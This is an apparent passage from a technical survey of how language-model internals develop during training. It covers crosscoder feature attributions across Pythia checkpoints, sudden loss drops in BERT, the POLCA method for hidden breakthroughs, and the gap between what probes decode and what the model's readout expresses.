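Feature 14228, which responds to multi-word names and titles, has the triple [0.08, 0.15, 0.77] for the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Indirect effects of 0.04, 0.075 and 0.385 would give this triple, but so would effects a tenth as large. The triple shows when the feature mattered most, but not how much. It also omits the sign of each effect. A feature with effects of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 gets [0.4, 0.2, 0.4], the same triple as a feature that helped at all three checkpoints, with effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2.

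Features can keep changing after accuracy levels off. A feature for prepositions has the triple [0.00, 0.01, 0.99], so nearly all of its measured effect comes from the final checkpoint, although accuracy had levelled off by the middle one. In another model, OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations in the middle layer kept changing until 3 trillion.

A feature's strength can also be a poor guide to its effect. Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. For Pythia-1B at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, on sentences with a distracting noun, the ratio of the damage had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the relative indirect effect but only 0.32 with the relative decoder norm. The norm correlated much better in most later comparisons, so the mismatch may be largest early in training.

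This method can't measure how steeply a feature forms, because a single interval, from 4 billion to 286 billion tokens, covers almost 99% of training. The checkpoints were also chosen for their jumps in accuracy, so one would need measurements from intervals of similar length without a jump to find out whether features change more during jumps.

Ge and colleagues' crosscoder on Pythia-160M gives a finer view, with its three features that took turns contributing most to agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". To measure these contributions, they paired each of 1,000 sentences *x* with a version $\tilde x$ in which they swapped singular and plural. At checkpoint $\theta$, a feature's contribution is approximately

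$$\mathrm{attr}_i^\theta = \big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde x)\big]\;\big(d_i^\theta \cdot \nabla m\big)$$

where *m* is now the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and $\nabla m$ is its gradient with respect to the activation.

Two features for plural nouns, one of them specialised for subjects, emerged before feature 68813, which marks compound subjects and phrases such as "near the desk". The two features for phrase endings emerged after that. The same ability thus depended on different features at different times, which an accuracy curve can't show.

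Under this formula, a feature that is equally active in both versions of a sentence scores zero, so the features for phrase endings must also respond to whether the subject is singular or plural. Because a crosscoder uses the same code at every checkpoint, apart from its gate, a feature's score changes over time mainly because its decoder vector $d_i^\theta$ or the gradient changes. The gradient depends on the later layers and the readout, so one feature's score can overtake another's even if neither feature has changed.

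### Sudden drops and hidden breakthroughs

Some drops in the loss coincide with changes inside the model. In an early study, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that predicts masked words from the text on both sides. With every random seed they tried, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to attend from one word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its object. The model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones improved sharply later in the same drop.

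They dated each change by the step *t* that maximises

$$\big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

where *f* is the measured quantity and $\Delta$ a fixed number of steps. This is the point at which the curve speeds up most. Smooth curves have such a point too, so the formula dates a change without testing whether it was abrupt. Other evidence supports abruptness here, since the changes also appear in continuous measures and therefore don't result from scoring each answer as right or wrong.

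To test whether the attention pattern matters, Chen and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the penalised model judged 67% of sentence pairs correctly, compared with 74% for the ordinary one, and its accuracy on grammar showed no clear jump. This is evidence that the attention pattern contributes to the jump. But chance is 50%, so the penalised model still learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. The penalty also raised the loss from 1.77 to 2.02, so it probably harmed more than grammar.

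The loss can also look smooth while its parts change abruptly, since many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for such changes by splitting the loss in two ways, by token and by direction in the space of the model's weights. When training moves the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the movement along a unit direction *b* changes the loss on token *x* by approximately

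$$\big(b \cdot \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\big)$$

plus a correction for curvature. If the gradient along *b* is −2 and the weights move by 0.01, the token's loss falls by 0.02. If movement along another direction raises it by 0.02, the token's total loss stays flat. Their method, POLCA, adds up these changes over training for directions in which the loss curves strongly. For each direction, it then groups tokens with similar curves.

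The first test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but at most 51% of the tokens in any group required carrying a 1. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in one group did. In 35.5% of POLCA's groups, the point of greatest acceleration came after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened. No group based on ordinary loss had such a late point.

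The carrying result shows that POLCA can find a skill that ordinary loss curves don't separate, although 97% is the best result among many groups. The 35.5% is weaker evidence for hidden jumps, because Kangaslahti and colleagues dated them with the same acceleration formula, which can't distinguish a late jump from a late gradual change. Some of the curves may also describe changes that cancel out. On average, the loss rose along a given direction for 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens. Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded these tokens before grouping the rest, but the remaining tokens' losses could still rise along other directions, so a sudden fall along one direction need not improve the prediction.

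In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found groups for grammatical constructions, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The method is hard to scale because it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations. Its directions are in the model's weights, so a hidden breakthrough doesn't identify a dictionary feature. One could look for a link by training a crosscoder on the same closely spaced checkpoints and checking whether a feature's decoder norm rises when the tokens it helps to predict show a breakthrough.

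### A gap between encoding and expression

Accuracy, loss and the effects of features on the output all depend on the readout. If *h* is the final hidden state and $r_v$ the readout row for token *v*, the change in the token's logit between two checkpoints is

$$\Delta \ell_v = \Delta h \cdot r_v + h \cdot \Delta r_v + \Delta h \cdot \Delta r_v$$

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together.

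Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) after a plural subject and (−1, 0) after a singular one, and the readout row for "are" minus the row for "is" is (0, 1). The hidden state fully distinguishes plural from singular, but the model's preference for "are" over "is" is 0 in both cases. If the readout difference turns to (0.6, 0.8), the preference after a plural subject becomes 0.6, although the hidden state hasn't changed. If the hidden state after a plural subject turns to (0.8, 0.6) instead, the preference also becomes 0.6, so the outputs alone don't show which of the two turned. If both turn, the preference becomes 0.96, which is 0.24 less than the sum of the two separate effects.

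He and colleagues call information available when a linear probe can decode it from the hidden state, and natively expressed when the model's own readout scores the correct answer above the alternatives. They compared availability and native expression in Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B.

| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
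|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 100% | 55% |
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 85% | 90% |

In the agreement tasks, the hidden states encode the subject's number by step 512, when the outputs are still at chance or below. Probes that used only the prompt's tokens or random features stayed near chance. The hidden states' lead over the outputs is short for simple sentences, since Pythia-1B's outputs are right 80% of the time by step 1,000. For sentences with relative clauses, a gap between the probes and the outputs remains at the end of training. The pronoun task shows no lead. A probe learns its direction from labelled examples, so it can find information that the model isn't using.

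A slow readout can't fully explain the gap. He et al. also decoded the step-512 hidden states with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints, and even the best stayed at chance on the simple sentences. The hidden states therefore probably also had to change before the readout could use what they encoded.

Later readouts improved ordinary next-token prediction. The step-1,000 readout lowered Pythia-1B's loss on step-256 hidden states by 1.50 nats and on step-512 states by 0.15 nats. However, only 2.3% of the test tokens came from English text, whereas English makes up about 97% of the Pile, Pythia's training data. On the English tokens, the best intermediate readouts lowered the loss by only 0.05 and 0.06 nats. By this measure, the readout lagged only slightly on English.

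### When the readout reorganises

He et al. located the readout's main period of change with six measures, including how much the features' decoder norms change and how far their directions rotate. They combined these into a score that is high only when all six measures are high at once. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. To estimate how often such a peak would arise by chance, they shifted each measure in time independently and recalculated the score. The resulting *p*-values were 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest.

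The readout also becomes organised by meaning in this period. He et al. tested whether a linear probe on the readout rows of Pythia-160M could recognise 35 categories from the dictionary WordNet, such as nouns for animals. All 35 were decodable by step 1,000, and 33 made their largest gain in decodability between steps 128 and 1,000.

The evidence from outside Pythia is weaker. In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1–3% into the main stage of pretraining, but the *p*-value was 0.12, meaning that about one in eight of the random shifts produced a peak at least as pronounced. The three Pythia models share a tokenizer, a data order and a warmup length, so we can't conclude from their agreement that other models reorganise at the same point.

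To test what controls the timing, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate.

| Readout learning rate | Median feature peaks at | Readout features change fastest at |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Step 128 | Step 2,048 |
| Normal | Step 64 | Step 1,024 |
| Four times | Step 32 | Step 512 |

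A faster readout also closed the gap between encoding and expression sooner, although this test used the frequency class of the next token instead of grammar. At the point of fastest change, the validation loss was 5.13 nats with the fast readout and 3.72 nats with the slow one, so the same change in the readout can occur at very different losses. By the end of training, all four models' losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

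The fourth model had the normal readout learning rate but half the warmup, 715 steps instead of 1,430. Neither date changed. This is evidence against the readout reorganising because the warmup ends, which would otherwise be a natural explanation for the timing in Pythia. However, most checkpoints were at steps that were powers of two, so a shift of less than a factor of two could have gone unnoticed.

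These experiments included only one training run per setting. The readout held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. Since the study followed features of the readout, it doesn't show whether a shorter warmup would change when features emerge in the middle layers.

For Pythia, the readout's reorganisation overlaps with both the rise in agreement accuracy and the start of emergent feature growth. Decoder norms from a middle-layer crosscoder don't depend directly on the readout, but relative indirect effects do. A feature could therefore have little effect at 1 billion tokens (about step 512) because the readout can't yet turn what the feature encodes into output probabilities. To check this, one could replace the difference in verb probabilities with the score of a grammatical-number probe fitted to the final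 hidden state at the same checkpoint. If removing the feature lowers the probe's score but barely changes the verb probabilities, the feature already carries information about grammatical number that the outputs don't yet reflect.
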